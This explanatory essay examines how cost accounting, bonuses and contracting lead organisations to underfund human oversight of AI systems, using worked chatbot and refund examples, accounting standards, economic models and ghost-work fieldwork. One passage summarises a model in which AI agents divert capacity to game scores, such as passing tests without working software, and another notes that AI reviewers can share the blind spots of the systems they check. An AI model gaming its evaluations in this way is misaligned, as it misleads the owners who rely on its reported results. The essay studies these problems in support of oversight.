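# How cost accounting shrinks budgets for human oversight of AI systems

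## The human work that remains after automation, and where it appears in the accounts

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to check its outputs, correct them, stop the system when it goes wrong, or respond to those it has harmed. Cost accounting traces an organisation's spending to its activities so that managers can set budgets and judge whether a project pays. When a company or public body automates a task, it sets the budget, including any money for oversight, based on an estimate of what the automation will save. Oversight may be limited partly because accounts show the wages saved much more clearly than the work that remains.

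Take an ordinary case. An online retailer puts a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in everyday language, in front of its customer-support team. The bot deals with deliveries, returns and refunds, and most customers never reach a person. People still do a good deal of work around it:

- Someone reads a sample of finished conversations and marks the wrong answers.
- Agents take the exceptions, the conversations that the bot cannot finish, such as a refund split across two cards and a gift voucher.
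- Someone hears appeals from customers who think the bot wrongly refused them.
- An analyst watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as customers' questions or the product range change.
- Someone rewrites the bot's instructions whenever the returns policy changes.
- If the bot starts promising refunds that the company does not offer, someone has to notice, switch it off, find the affected customers and put things right.

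Residual work is all the human work that remains after an organisation has automated a task. Oversight work is the part of it that checks, corrects or stops the system, or answers people the system has harmed. A support agent who reverses a refund that the bot got wrong is doing oversight work, while one who takes a query too unusual for the bot to handle is doing other residual work. In a busy team, one person may do both within an hour, which makes the oversight budget (the money and staff time set aside for oversight work) hard to separate from the budget for other work.

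*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight by how far the overseers are from the system. Some work in real time and change or halt single outputs before they cause harm. Others review the system's record over days or weeks, then retrain or redesign the system. Compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. The framework also treats oversight as deliberate, which means an organisation has to name and train the overseers, place them in its structure, and give them time and resources. An oversight duty assigned to nobody has no post, and without a post it is unlikely to have a budget line.

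An organization can partly choose how much checking to pay for. Suppose the bot holds 1.2 million conversations a year and gets 3% of them wrong, which makes 36,000 errors. Reviewers read a random 2% of conversations (the review rate) and catch 70% of the errors in what they read (the detection rate). They therefore find 0.02 × 0.70, or 1.4%, of all errors, which is about 500. With a review rate of 10%, they would find about 2,500. At five minutes a conversation, the smaller sample takes 2,000 hours a year and the larger one 10,000, roughly the difference between one full-time reviewer and six. The smaller sample is enough to estimate how often the bot errs, and so to decide whether to withdraw it, but it does very little for the customers affected by the roughly 35,500 errors it misses.

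### Why the leftover work is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work that automation leaves to people, mainly operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It begins with designers who think the operator is unreliable and want to remove the post. These designers still leave the operator every task they cannot work out how to automate, and the result may be an arbitrary set of tasks with little support for any of them.

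Two duties remain in her account: monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it. Taking over requires skills that operators no longer get to practise because of automation. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may perform like a novice. He can make the process oscillate around its target and then struggle to tell whether the plant or his own correction is at fault. He also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Operators on manual control might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to develop this understanding, but someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time.

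Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments, which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy out readings without taking them in. If the organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person also has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to reject.

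Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. A manager who looked only at the number of interventions would conclude that these systems need the least training.

Staffing estimates can also go wrong when they are based on the number of queries rather than the time they take. Suppose that of every 100 queries, 80 are easy and take four minutes each, while 20 are hard and take fifteen, for a total of 620 minutes. A bot that answers all the easy ones removes 80% of the queries but only 320 minutes, about half the work. If the manager then cuts the team by 80%, 124 minutes of staff time are left for 300 minutes of hard queries.

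Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and her knowledge of particular plants, and some of her argument applies less well to a support desk than to a refinery. A reviewer can read yesterday's transcripts at leisure, and nobody has to take over within seconds. A bot that errs every day also keeps its overseers in practice, an exception she allowed for in plants with frequent alarms. Her point about the loss of knowledge applies better. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits would not have. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review using case studies from three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies persisted.

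*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's marking of student answers. Each participant was given 82 answers and 20 minutes, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were intended to help design better interfaces, so they are evidence of how the work feels under time pressure but only weak evidence of how many errors it catches.

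### Where the cost is recorded

A company's income statement subtracts costs from revenue to reach profit. It first subtracts cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of delivering what customers paid for, and then operating expenses, which include engineering, marketing, legal advice and management. A software firm that treats support as part of its service may count the agents who take over from its bot under cost of revenue, while its operating expenses include the analyst who watches for drift, along with the other engineers. Neither line lists oversight separately, although new US expense disclosures will divide such lines more finely.

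The cost of human work may also be included in a supplier's invoice. A retailer that rents its chatbot pays a fee per month or per conversation, and the supplier may employ people to label, review or even write the replies. The retailer's books show one sum for software, which can include ghost work, the paid human work that keeps an apparently automated service running and that customers do not see.

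Some of the human work that remains after automation has no line of its own in the accounts. When a warehouse manager spends Friday afternoon sorting out deliveries that a retailer's chatbot rebooked wrongly, her salary stays in the warehouse budget and the chatbot project looks cheaper than it is. Customers also do some of the work when they rephrase a question four times, compare the answer with the website, or ring their bank to reverse a charge. The retailer's books have no entry for this work unless a refund, a claim or a lost sale follows. Failure cost is the loss from errors that reach users, whoever bears it, but a company's accounts can contain only the share that falls on the company. Some firms keep cost-of-quality accounts, which set spending on inspection beside the cost of failure, but an ordinary income statement does not show this comparison.

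### Building and watching under the accounting rules

The year in which a cost appears in the accounts matters, as does the line it appears on. A company can expense a cost, charging all of it against profit in the period when it occurs, or capitalise it, recording the spending as an asset and charging it against profit over several years.

Suppose the retailer has built its own chatbot and expects to use it for three years. Each $90,000 of capitalised building cost reduces profit by $30,000 a year, while two reviewers who together cost $90,000 a year reduce it by $90,000 every year. For a manager who has to improve this year's profit, cutting the reviewers helps three times as much as spending $90,000 less on the software would have. The difference is larger in EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a measure of profit that many investors follow, because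 it excludes the yearly charge for capitalised software.

In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for companies. Under FASB's *Intangibles—Goodwill and Other—Internal-Use Software (Subtopic 350-40)* (2025), a company begins to capitalise software for its own use once management has committed the money and the project is likely to be completed and do its job. The company may then capitalise employees' pay for the time they spend directly on design, coding, installation and testing. It must stop when the software is substantially complete and ready for use. The amended rules become compulsory for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Until a company adopts them, it follows an older version that divides each project into stages. *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* (Prince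 and Orrell, 2025) describes the change as a move from stages to principles. The change does not affect how companies account for oversight costs, as they will continue to expense training and maintenance, according to *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025) by the accounting firm KPMG.

Many other countries use the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Under its *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), or IAS 38, a company capitalises development spending once it can demonstrate six things, including that the project is technically feasible, that the company has the resources to finish it, and that the cost can be measured reliably.

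| Spending on the chatbot | Under FASB rules | Under IASB rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and testing before launch | Capitalise once the project passes the threshold | Capitalise once the project meets the six conditions |
| Training staff to run or check it | Expense | Expense |
| Maintenance after launch | Expense | Expense |
| New functions after launch | Capitalise if they pass the threshold | Capitalise only rarely |
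| Setting up a supplier's hosted chatbot | Capitalise eligible set-up costs | Usually expense |

Neither text explicitly mentions monitoring a live AI system. Monitoring is an expense because it is not on the list of costs that a company may capitalise, and because capitalisation ends before monitoring begins. A company may be able to capitalise the cost of a tester reading 500 trial conversations in the week before launch, but must expense the cost of the same tester reading 500 real conversations the week after. Under the US rules, an engineer who teaches the bot to handle gift cards may also be creating an asset, whereas one who stops it giving wrong answers about refunds is doing maintenance.

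Under IAS 38, an asset must be something the company controls and expects to benefit from. Employees can resign, so a skilled team hardly ever counts as an asset, while the software it writes often does. In 2020 the committee that interprets the international standards applied this reasoning to a supplier of outsourced services that trains its staff to understand a client's equipment and processes. The committee concluded that the supplier must expense the training, even when the contract lets it charge the client for it. The same would seem to apply to a contractor that trains reviewers for a client's AI system.

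In FASB's consultations, investors generally opposed any large increase in capitalised software, because they want to compare earnings across companies and some distrust the amount of management judgement involved. If a company were free to capitalise its checkers' wages, it could present ordinary running costs as investment.

The difference in accounting treatment between building an AI system and overseeing it may also be smaller than the general rule implies. Under the amended US text, a company with novel or unproven software must resolve the uncertainty through coding and testing before it can capitalise costs, and by then little building may remain. FASB accepts that firms selling software as an online service may expense most of their spending on novel products. It declined to give specific guidance on the cost of training an AI model. A retailer that rents a chatbot and reports under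 the international rules will usually expense both the set-up and the oversight, so the accounting treatment hardly favours either in this common arrangement.

A company cannot set aside a provision on launch day for the cost of supervising a chatbot over the next three years. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (2026) defines a provision as a liability of uncertain timing or amount, such as a warranty, and rules out provisions for the costs of operating in the future. In the standard's own example, a factory owner has no present obligation to pay for smoke filters, even if the law requires them, because the owner could avoid the expense by changing how the factory operates. By the same reasoning, a legal duty to supervise a retailer's chatbot next year creates no liability this year, because the retailer could switch the chatbot off.

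Companies account for job cuts differently. Under the IFRS Foundation's text, a company records the direct costs of a restructuring as soon as it has a detailed plan and has either started it or announced it to those affected. These costs exclude retraining the staff who stay and investing in new systems. The accounts can therefore show the cost of shrinking a support team when the company announces the cuts, while the cost of the people who will oversee the system replacing that team appears year by year.

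The ban covers next year's rent and electricity as well as next year's reviewers. But a company must record a provision if the bot has already caused harm that the company has to make good, and the company can estimate the cost. A supplier that has promised human review at a fixed price must also record the expected loss if the unavoidable cost of the contract exceeds what the contract will bring in. The IASB proposed amendments to IAS 37 in November 2024 and was still taking tentative decisions on them in 2026. Under the current rules, failure costs can enter the accounts before they are paid only once the failure has happened, and planned oversight has to go in the internal budget, where no standard-setter requires it.

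### The usual business case

The internal budget normally begins with a business case, which in its simplest form estimates the gain as the wages a project will remove minus the price of the system. If the retailer removes 40 posts at $45,000 each and pays a licence fee of $600,000, the estimated gain is $1.8 million minus $600,000, or $1.2 million a year. The project's budget then records this sum as saved by automation, often before anyone has shown that the saving exists. This recorded sum is called the booked saving.

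The projected saving of $1.2 million leaves out the cost of residual work. If eight people are still needed to review, repair and maintain, they cost $360,000 and the true saving is $840,000. The saving would disappear only if residual work took up about 27 of the 40 posts, so a business case can omit this work and still recommend the right project. But once the finance department has cut the full $1.2 million from next year's budget, there is no budget line to pay the eight people.

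Economists use a similar comparison to forecast how fast automation will spread. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises a model of when firms would profit from replacing workers with computer vision (software that interprets images). In its worked example, a small bakery has five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their work checking food quality. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. In the model, only 23% of US pay for tasks exposed to computer vision goes to work that firms could automate at a profit. The comparison assumes that the system is as accurate as the workers it replaces, so the only benefit is lower labour cost. That simplification is reasonable in a forecast. In a budget for one particular system, it would exclude the possibility that the machine makes more mistakes than the staff did,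 or different ones, and that possibility is the reason for paying anybody to check.

It is harder to establish whether real companies plan this crudely. According to TechTarget's *Is AI really cheaper than human workers?*, a trade-press article, most organisations compare salaries with little more than licence and computing fees. Eric Helmer, chief technology officer of the software-support company Rimini Street, said the full cost is often two to three times the first projection. Another executive said that support, evaluation, rework and oversight can eliminate the projected return in complex or risky work. These are the impressions of vendors and consultants, some of whom sell help with this problem, and the article does not draw on a survey of business cases.

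TechTarget also gives examples of firms that calculated the costs properly. A drinks distributor priced an AI system for signing up new customers, found that it would cost as much as paying the existing team for about three years, and kept the team. At the legal-software company Litera, AI writes nearly 70% of the production code, but an engineer reviews every line before release. TechTarget's evidence suggests that the omission is common but not universal.

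### Four claims to keep apart

The argument that cost accounting shrinks oversight budgets joins together four claims:

1. The work remains. After an organisation automates a task, people still have to do a substantial amount of oversight work.
2. The budget left it out. The organisation set aside too little money or time for that work, or none.
3. Cutting it reduced safety. More errors reached users, or worse ones, because fewer people were checking.
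4. The way accountants booked it caused the cut. Managers would have kept the work if the same cost had appeared elsewhere in the accounts, or in another year.

Whether a budget omits review work, whether the company loses useful oversight, and whether accounting caused that loss are separate questions. Staff can go on doing the omitted work unpaid. A company can dismiss reviewers who were catching almost nothing and lose little by it. It can also dismiss good reviewers because revenue has collapsed, or because managers sincerely believe the system has improved, and different bookkeeping would not have saved those jobs.

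No single kind of evidence covers all four. Fieldwork among hidden workers can show that the work remains. Staffing figures can show a cut, but seldom the reason for it. Accident investigators examine whether missing oversight contributed to harm, but usually say less about budgets. Experiments measure how many errors a checker catches, which helps show whether a cut could matter, but they don't involve accounts.

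Testing the claim about bookkeeping requires a case in which the accounting treatment changed while the work and its cost stayed the same. Such cases are rare, but the 2025 US amendment may come close to providing one. Companies that build novel software will probably expense more of the building cost once they adopt it, while their treatment of oversight will not change. If the accounting treatment drives the cuts, oversight at those companies should fare better against development spending than it did before.

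## Economic theory: why a company may buy too little oversight

A company can forecast its costs correctly, keep honest books and still pay for less checking than would be best for everyone its system affects. Economists have several explanations, most of which start from the fact that whoever decides how much to spend on checks seldom bears all the losses that the checks prevent.

### One system, three ledgers

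Suppose an automated system makes 1,000,000 refund decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Each of the 10,000 errors costs $200 if nobody catches it. Reviewing a decision costs $1, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the decisions they review.

With no review, errors cost $2.0 million. If people review every decision, the reviewers cost $1.0 million and miss 2,000 errors, which cost another $400,000. The total is $1.4 million, so full review saves society $600,000.

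Now suppose the company bears half of each loss, and customers who give up on their refunds bear the rest. Without review, errors cost the company $1.0 million. With full review, it pays $1.2 million, made up of $1.0 million for reviewers and $200,000 for the errors they miss. The refunds department's budget covers the reviewers but none of the losses, so its manager pays $1.0 million for full review and nothing for no review.

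| Whose costs | No review | Full review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $2.0m | $1.4m | Full review |
| A company that bears half the failure cost | $1.0m | $1.2m | No review |
| A department that pays only for reviewers | $0 | $1.0m | No review |

In general, a review pays for itself when

detection rate × error rate × loss borne > cost of a review

For society, the left side is 0.80 × 0.01 × $200, or $1.60, which is more than the $1 a review costs. For the company it is $0.80. For the department it is zero, so the manager would not buy reviews at any price.

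The company would choose full review if it bore more than $125 of each $200 loss, or 62.5%. If it bore only half, the manager would dismiss the reviewers even if head office charged the department with all the company's failure costs, because the total cost would be $1.2 million with the reviewers and $1.0 million without them. Better internal accounting would therefore not change the decision. Only a change in who bears the loss, for example through liability law, would do so.

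If the company instead bears 80% of the loss, it pays $1.6 million without review and $1.32 million with it. The company therefore gains from keeping the reviewers, but the manager still saves $1.0 million by dismissing them. Here the way the company divides costs among departments is enough to cause the cut, and charging failure costs to the department would prevent it.

The same formula also shows when a company can reasonably drop oversight. If a better model halves the error rate to 0.5%, a review is worth only $0.80, even to society. The example also assumes that reviewers never overturn any of the 990,000 correct decisions. If they wrongly reversed just 0.3% of them, they would create almost 3,000 new errors costing $200 each, which would cancel nearly the whole benefit of full review. The 80% detection rate is another assumption, and experiments on how well people check AI can test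 it.

The average loss may be $200 even if nearly all errors cost about $100, because about one a year costs $1 million. If these disasters occur at random, more than a third of years will have none, and a manager who estimates the loss from one of those years will put it at $100. A review will then appear to be worth $0.80, and the manager will cut it, just as a company that bore half the loss would.

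### Reviewing the risky cases first

Some decisions are more likely to be wrong than others, so a company can choose which ones to review. Suppose a risk score flags 100,000 decisions with an error rate of 6%. Those decisions contain 6,000 of the errors. The other 900,000 contain 4,000, an error rate of about 0.44%. Reviewing a flagged decision is worth $9.60 to society and $4.80 to the company that bears half the loss. Reviewing one of the others is worth $0.71 to society, which is less than the review costs.

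If the company reviews only the flagged tenth, it spends $100,000 and lets 5,200 errors through. The total cost to society is $1.14 million, compared with $1.4 million under full review. The company could therefore cut 90% of the reviewing and leave society better off, although 3,200 more errors would reach users.

Ranking decisions by risk also narrows the disagreement between the company and society. Society gains from reviewing any decision with more than a 0.625% chance of error, and the company gains once the chance exceeds 1.25%, so they disagree only about the decisions in between. The department's manager bears none of the loss and so still has no financial reason to review even the riskiest decision.

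All this depends on the score, because if the system is confident when it is wrong, its worst errors will be among the decisions that nobody reads. The company can detect this by reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged decisions. The formula undervalues this sample because it counts the errors that reviewers catch but leaves out what the company learns about the unflagged decisions they didn't review.

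### Better records and worse service

Suppose the company cuts the review rate from 100% to 10% and picks the decisions at random. The system itself does not change.

| | 100% reviewed | 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewers | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Errors found | 8,000 | 800 |
| Errors that reach users | 2,000 | 9,200 |
| Errors found per 1,000 reviews | 8 | 8 |

A monthly report that counts the errors found would show a 90% improvement, even though the number of errors reaching users had more than quadrupled. The manager who made the cut would appear to have saved $900,000 and improved quality.

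A manager can easily see that the system is no better than before by dividing errors found by reviews done, as in the last row. Complaints also help, because they rise from 200 to 920 if one harmed user in ten complains, but they may arrive months later and go to another department.

Factories have a similar problem with maintenance and training. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and oil. They model a process's capability as a stock that improvement work builds up and wear runs down. When output falls short of its target, staff can skip maintenance and training to free time for production. Output rises at once, while capability takes time to decline. During this "grace period" the firm has more output and a smaller maintenance bill. When capability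 falls, output drops below target again and staff skip still more maintenance, a cycle Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap.

Managers caught in it tend to conclude, wrongly, that their staff had been idle. In one of the paper's illustrations, managers press for the equivalent of six more productive hours per person each week. Staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by neglecting training and process improvement. Managers who cannot see the neglected work attribute all six hours to harder work, which overestimates the effect of pressure threefold. Similarly, if the manager of a review team doubles the number of transcripts each reviewer must finish, reviewers may skim, so that the number of finished reviews rises while the detection rate falls.

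The theory fits some kinds of oversight better than others. Repenning and Sterman class the reworking of defective products as extra effort, which helps only while it continues. Only removing the cause of the defects improves the process. A reviewer who corrects one refund after another is doing rework, whereas an analyst who finds out why the system misreads the refund policy is improving the process. The argument therefore supports the analyst's budget more than the reviewer's. The evidence is also limited to firms the researchers chose to study and to simulations of a hypothetical process. It explains how a trap can form and persist, but does not establish how many firms are in one.

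### Bonuses for the work that is easy to measure

A company might try to fix these problems by rewarding managers for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show when this makes matters worse. In their model, an employer hires a worker who divides his attention among several tasks. The employer cannot observe this attention directly and has only imperfect measures of what it produces. The worker's pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus on each measure:

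pay = fixed sum + (bonus rate 1 × measure 1) + (bonus rate 2 × measure 2) + …

Bonuses make pay uncertain because the measures depend partly on luck, so a worker who dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept them. The employer therefore sets bonus rates to maximize the benefit minus the worker's cost of effort and this risk premium.

A bigger bonus for one task brings more effort to that task, but it draws effort away from any others that compete for the same attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract when an important task is hard enough to measure, even if the employer could measure the other tasks well.

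A refunds manager is in a similar position. The cost per refund appears every month, but the harm from missed errors may never appear. A bonus for lowering the cost per refund gives the manager a reason to spend less time and money on checking, even if nobody intended that.

The same problem arises when a worker uses a machine whose condition is hard to measure, because a strong bonus for output encourages him to neglect or abuse it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that most accounting systems depreciate an asset on a fixed schedule based on its original cost. Capitalised software is treated this way, so the yearly charge for a chatbot stays the same whether its answers are getting better or worse. A manager whose bonus depends on profit can let the chatbot's accuracy decline, and the accounts will show no charge for the decline until a failure becomes expensive.

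The paper suggests weaker bonuses as one remedy. Another is to split the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and someone else does the rest. A company could pay its operations manager partly by cost and put oversight under a person on a fixed salary. This would keep a cost bonus from distracting the overseer, but a more senior manager, who might also have a cost bonus, would still set the oversight budget. The company would also be relying on the overseer to work carefully without a reward for doing so. Random audits would reduce the underlying problem by making the quality of decisions easier to measure.

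### Contractors and the quality that no contract specifies

Companies often buy review work from outside suppliers. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) examine a government's similar choice between employing people to run a service and contracting it out. They apply their analysis mainly to prisons. They assume that no contract can cover every circumstance, so the provider can change how it works without breaking the contract.

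The provider can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. Further cost-cutting benefits society only while an extra dollar of effort saves more than that dollar plus the value of the lost quality. A private contractor continues until an extra dollar of effort saves only a dollar, because it keeps the savings while the buyer bears the loss of quality.

Suppose a contract requires a person to look at every flagged decision within a day but doesn't specify how carefully. The contractor could spend $60,000 on a faster procedure that saves it $100,000 in wages but lets through errors that cost others $70,000. The contractor would gain $40,000, but after counting the cost of the errors, there would be a net loss of $30,000. The buyer would have no claim, because the contractor kept to the contract.

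A public employee in the model needs the government's permission to make such a change. The two bargain over the saving minus the damage, which prevents excessive cost-cutting. But the employee keeps only part of any gain, so puts too little effort into finding savings or improvements. Contractors have a stronger incentive to improve quality because they can negotiate a higher price for it. A specialist review firm, for example, could develop better methods of finding errors than its client would. Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out always costs less in their model, but quality may be higher or lower.

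In-house provision protects quality here only because the party that suffers the damage must approve the change. A company department may lack this protection. If the refunds manager can dismiss reviewers without asking the people who handle complaints, he is in much the same position as the contractor.

Competition can eliminate the problem when buyers can judge quality and have a choice of suppliers at every quality level. Hart and colleagues thought it was plausible to assume that buyers could judge education, but probably wrong to assume the same of health care. Automated decisions also vary in how easily customers can judge them. Customers know when they have waited an hour for an answer, but someone who is wrongly refused and given a convincing explanation may never find out that the refusal was wrong.

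### Cheaper automation, expensive checking

The mix of costs is changing as AI improves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Two costs determine what happens to each task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

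cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. The model multiplies the wage by the whole delay, even if the check itself is quick, because the expert remains responsible for the outcome until it is known.

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task but leaves the cost of verifying it unchanged. A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the worker's wage. It can afford to check the result only if verification costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become worth automating even though no one can afford to check the results. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone".

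Hiring better experts may not help. Suppose an expert with twice the experience takes half as long over a check but earns 2.8 times as much per hour. Each check then costs about 40% more. The supply of experts may also shrink, because firms automate the junior work through which people learn to judge. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about lost skills in 1983. Experts' corrections also become training data, which makes their own tasks cheaper to automate.

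Catalini and colleagues expect firms to ration expert checks by sampling and triage, and to hire experts mainly where failures are expensive for the firm itself. In their formula, a firm's checking effort approaches zero as the fraction of society's loss that the firm bears approaches zero. That fraction is one half in the second ledger above. Another reason they give for underspending is that when one company develops checking tools or learns how a system fails, others benefit without paying, so each has some reason to wait for the rest.

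Two of the model's assumptions make its outlook more pessimistic than necessary. First, AI work that nobody can afford to verify adds nothing to useful output in the model, but the unreviewed refund system still makes 990,000 correct decisions. Second, once a machine can perform a check, as when software passes an automatic test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution instead of verification, so the verification that remains is expensive partly by definition. A real company pays for both automated and human checks, and its total oversight bill could fall. The argument is strongest for decisions whose errors take years to appear, such as long-term investments, and much weaker for refunds.

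### Whether AI reviewers make checking cheap

An AI reviewer could cost society less than full human review, even if it catches fewer errors. Suppose it checks each refund decision for one cent and catches 60% of the errors. Checking all the decisions costs $10,000 and lets 4,000 errors through, for a total cost to society of $810,000, compared with $1.4 million for full human review. A company would also have little reason to underspend, because the check pays for itself if the company bears as little as $1.67 of each $200 loss. Human reviewers would no longer be worth their cost for a typical decision, because the AI would have cut the error rate to about 0.4%.

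This result depends on whether the AI reviewer really catches 60% of errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it checks, so the results look safer than they are. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of the errors that engineers plant in a test, but only 10% of those the refund system actually makes. If the company trusts the test and dismisses its human reviewers, 9,000 errors get through and the cost to society is $1.81 million. If it uses both kinds of reviewer, the cost is about $1.37 million, slightly less than with people alone.

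With these figures, full human review costs more than it saves once the AI reviewer actually catches more than 37.5% of errors. To know whether it does, the company needs people to check a random sample of live decisions, including those the AI reviewer has passed.

Some work is inherently easy to check. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which a checker can confirm without understanding how the AI found them. Refund decisions are only partly easy to check. A program can confirm that an order number exists or that a payment matches the price, but it may not be able to tell whether a customer's account of a broken parcel is true.

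### Spending on verification or on more AI

Companies do not necessarily buy too little checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), written at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents, programs that act without step-by-step instructions. Each agent uses part of the capacity for useful work and diverts the rest to raising a score that the owner does not value. For instance, a coding agent might pass its tests without producing working software. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely.

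Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for faulty work. If one firm verifies more, its agent diverts less and the firm produces more. If all firms verify more, they compete for the same fixed supply of workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so agents resume some of their diversion and owners gain less than they expected. With no risk of a common loss, firms in the model would buy slightly too much verification, and a small cut by all of them would raise welfare. When the risk exists, more verification also protects other firms and households, so its overall effect on welfare can be positive or negative.

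Moving money from AI capacity to verification has a clearer effect. Firms own a little less capacity, but their agents divert less of it, so useful work hardly changes at first. Lower total diversion reduces the risk of a common loss, so welfare rises. In Pinter's numerical example, firms hold 1.196 units of capacity and agents divert 0.443 of them. Raising verification from 0.812 to 0.822 and cutting capacity by about 0.005 leaves spending almost unchanged and reduces diverted capacity by a little over 0.005.

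A company deciding on its AI budget faces a similar choice between a larger system and better checks on the one it has. Pinter's result supports shifting money to the checks, but only if the shift is small and firms make it together, starting from the mix each would choose for itself. The gain disappears if there is no common risk. A subsidy for verification would need a separate analysis, because firms might change their AI capacity in response. Verification in the model uses up goods, employs no one and works by discouraging diversion, so it is more like a set of hidden software tests than a team of people reading refund decisions.

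The size of the common risk is very uncertain. To get a rough idea, Pinter asked four large language models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers about an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. The central answers imply that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss would be 0.1% to 1.3% a year. At those values the risk adds little to diversion, so the gain from moving money into verification would probably be small.

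## Fieldwork and fraud cases: workers hidden behind automated services

The models in the previous section use a known cost for each review. Outsiders rarely know this cost for a real service, partly because the reviewers often work for contractors abroad. Researchers have learned about this work by talking to the workers, and regulators have learned about it by reading company messages during fraud investigations.

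### What Gray and Suri found

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined the term "ghost work" in their book *Ghost Work* (2019). They spent about five years studying workers in the United States and India on four platforms. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, businesses post small tasks, such as labelling a photograph, often for a few cents each. Microsoft uses its Universal Human Relevance System for similar tasks on its own products. LeadGenius organises teams that research sales contacts, and workers at Amara caption and translate videos.

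Gray and Suri posted surveys on the platforms as paid tasks. The surveys reached thousands of workers and showed who they were and why they did the work. Gray and Suri also interviewed workers in person and learned things a questionnaire would probably have missed. For instance, people who officially worked alone were sharing tips about good tasks and warnings about clients who didn't pay.

One of the book's examples is an identity check at the ride-hailing company Uber. A driver photographs himself before a shift, and software compares the picture with the one on file. If he has just shaved off his beard, the software may not recognise him, and a worker in India then has a short time to decide whether the two pictures show the same man. Neither knows that the other exists, but she is doing oversight work, and he may lose a day's earnings if she gets it wrong.

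The book's main argument concerns what Gray and Suri call automation's last mile, the gap between what software can do and what a service needs. People fill the gap, and engineers use their answers to help train software to do the same task. That work then disappears, but companies use the better software to attempt something harder, which creates new temporary tasks. Once software could recognise a car in a photograph, for example, companies wanted it to follow cars through video, and people had to label the video.

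Bainbridge described the work that one particular machine leaves to people. Gray and Suri describe a continuing process in which new human tasks appear as old ones are automated. A manager who expects each human task to end soon may therefore be right, but still be wrong to budget as if the need for human work will end. Their argument doesn't imply that the amount of work per customer stays the same, and a service could grow a hundredfold with the same number of people behind it. Gray and Suri also studied workers, not company accounts, so they could show that the work exists but not what share of a given service depends on it.

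Later estimates of the workforce vary widely with the definition. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How Many Online Workers Are There in the World?*, estimated that online labour platforms had 163 million registered profiles, but fewer than one in eight had ever led to paid work. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) put the number of online gig workers at between 154 million and 435 million. Both totals include freelance designers and programmers whose clients know they are hiring a person. Platform counts also omit many people who work directly for outsourcing firms and technology companies, including social media moderators and the remote staff who help stuck self-driving vehicles.

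The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook 2021* found that workers on online platforms earned $3.40 an hour on average, and that half earned less than $2.10. At $2.10 an hour, a five-minute check costs about 18 cents before the platform's fee. A company that leaves such checks out of a business case may therefore understate its costs by only a small amount, even if thousands of people do the checking.

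### Presto: people entered every order

Presto Automation sold fast-food restaurants a voice system, Presto Voice, that took orders at the drive-through. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto claimed in five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023 that the product eliminated human order taking. Presto settled the case in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings.

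The first version of Presto's own software turned a customer's speech into text and displayed it to off-site agents, mainly in the Philippines and India. An agent had to enter every order, and the software then read a confirmation back to the customer. In June 2023 Presto began to pilot a version that could complete some orders alone, but agents still entered about 70% of orders for the rest of that year.

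Presto had also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so it would be 100% even if an agent on another continent typed in every order, as long as nobody in the restaurant had to help. Even on this measure, Presto's own software averaged only 85% across its restaurants by December 2023.

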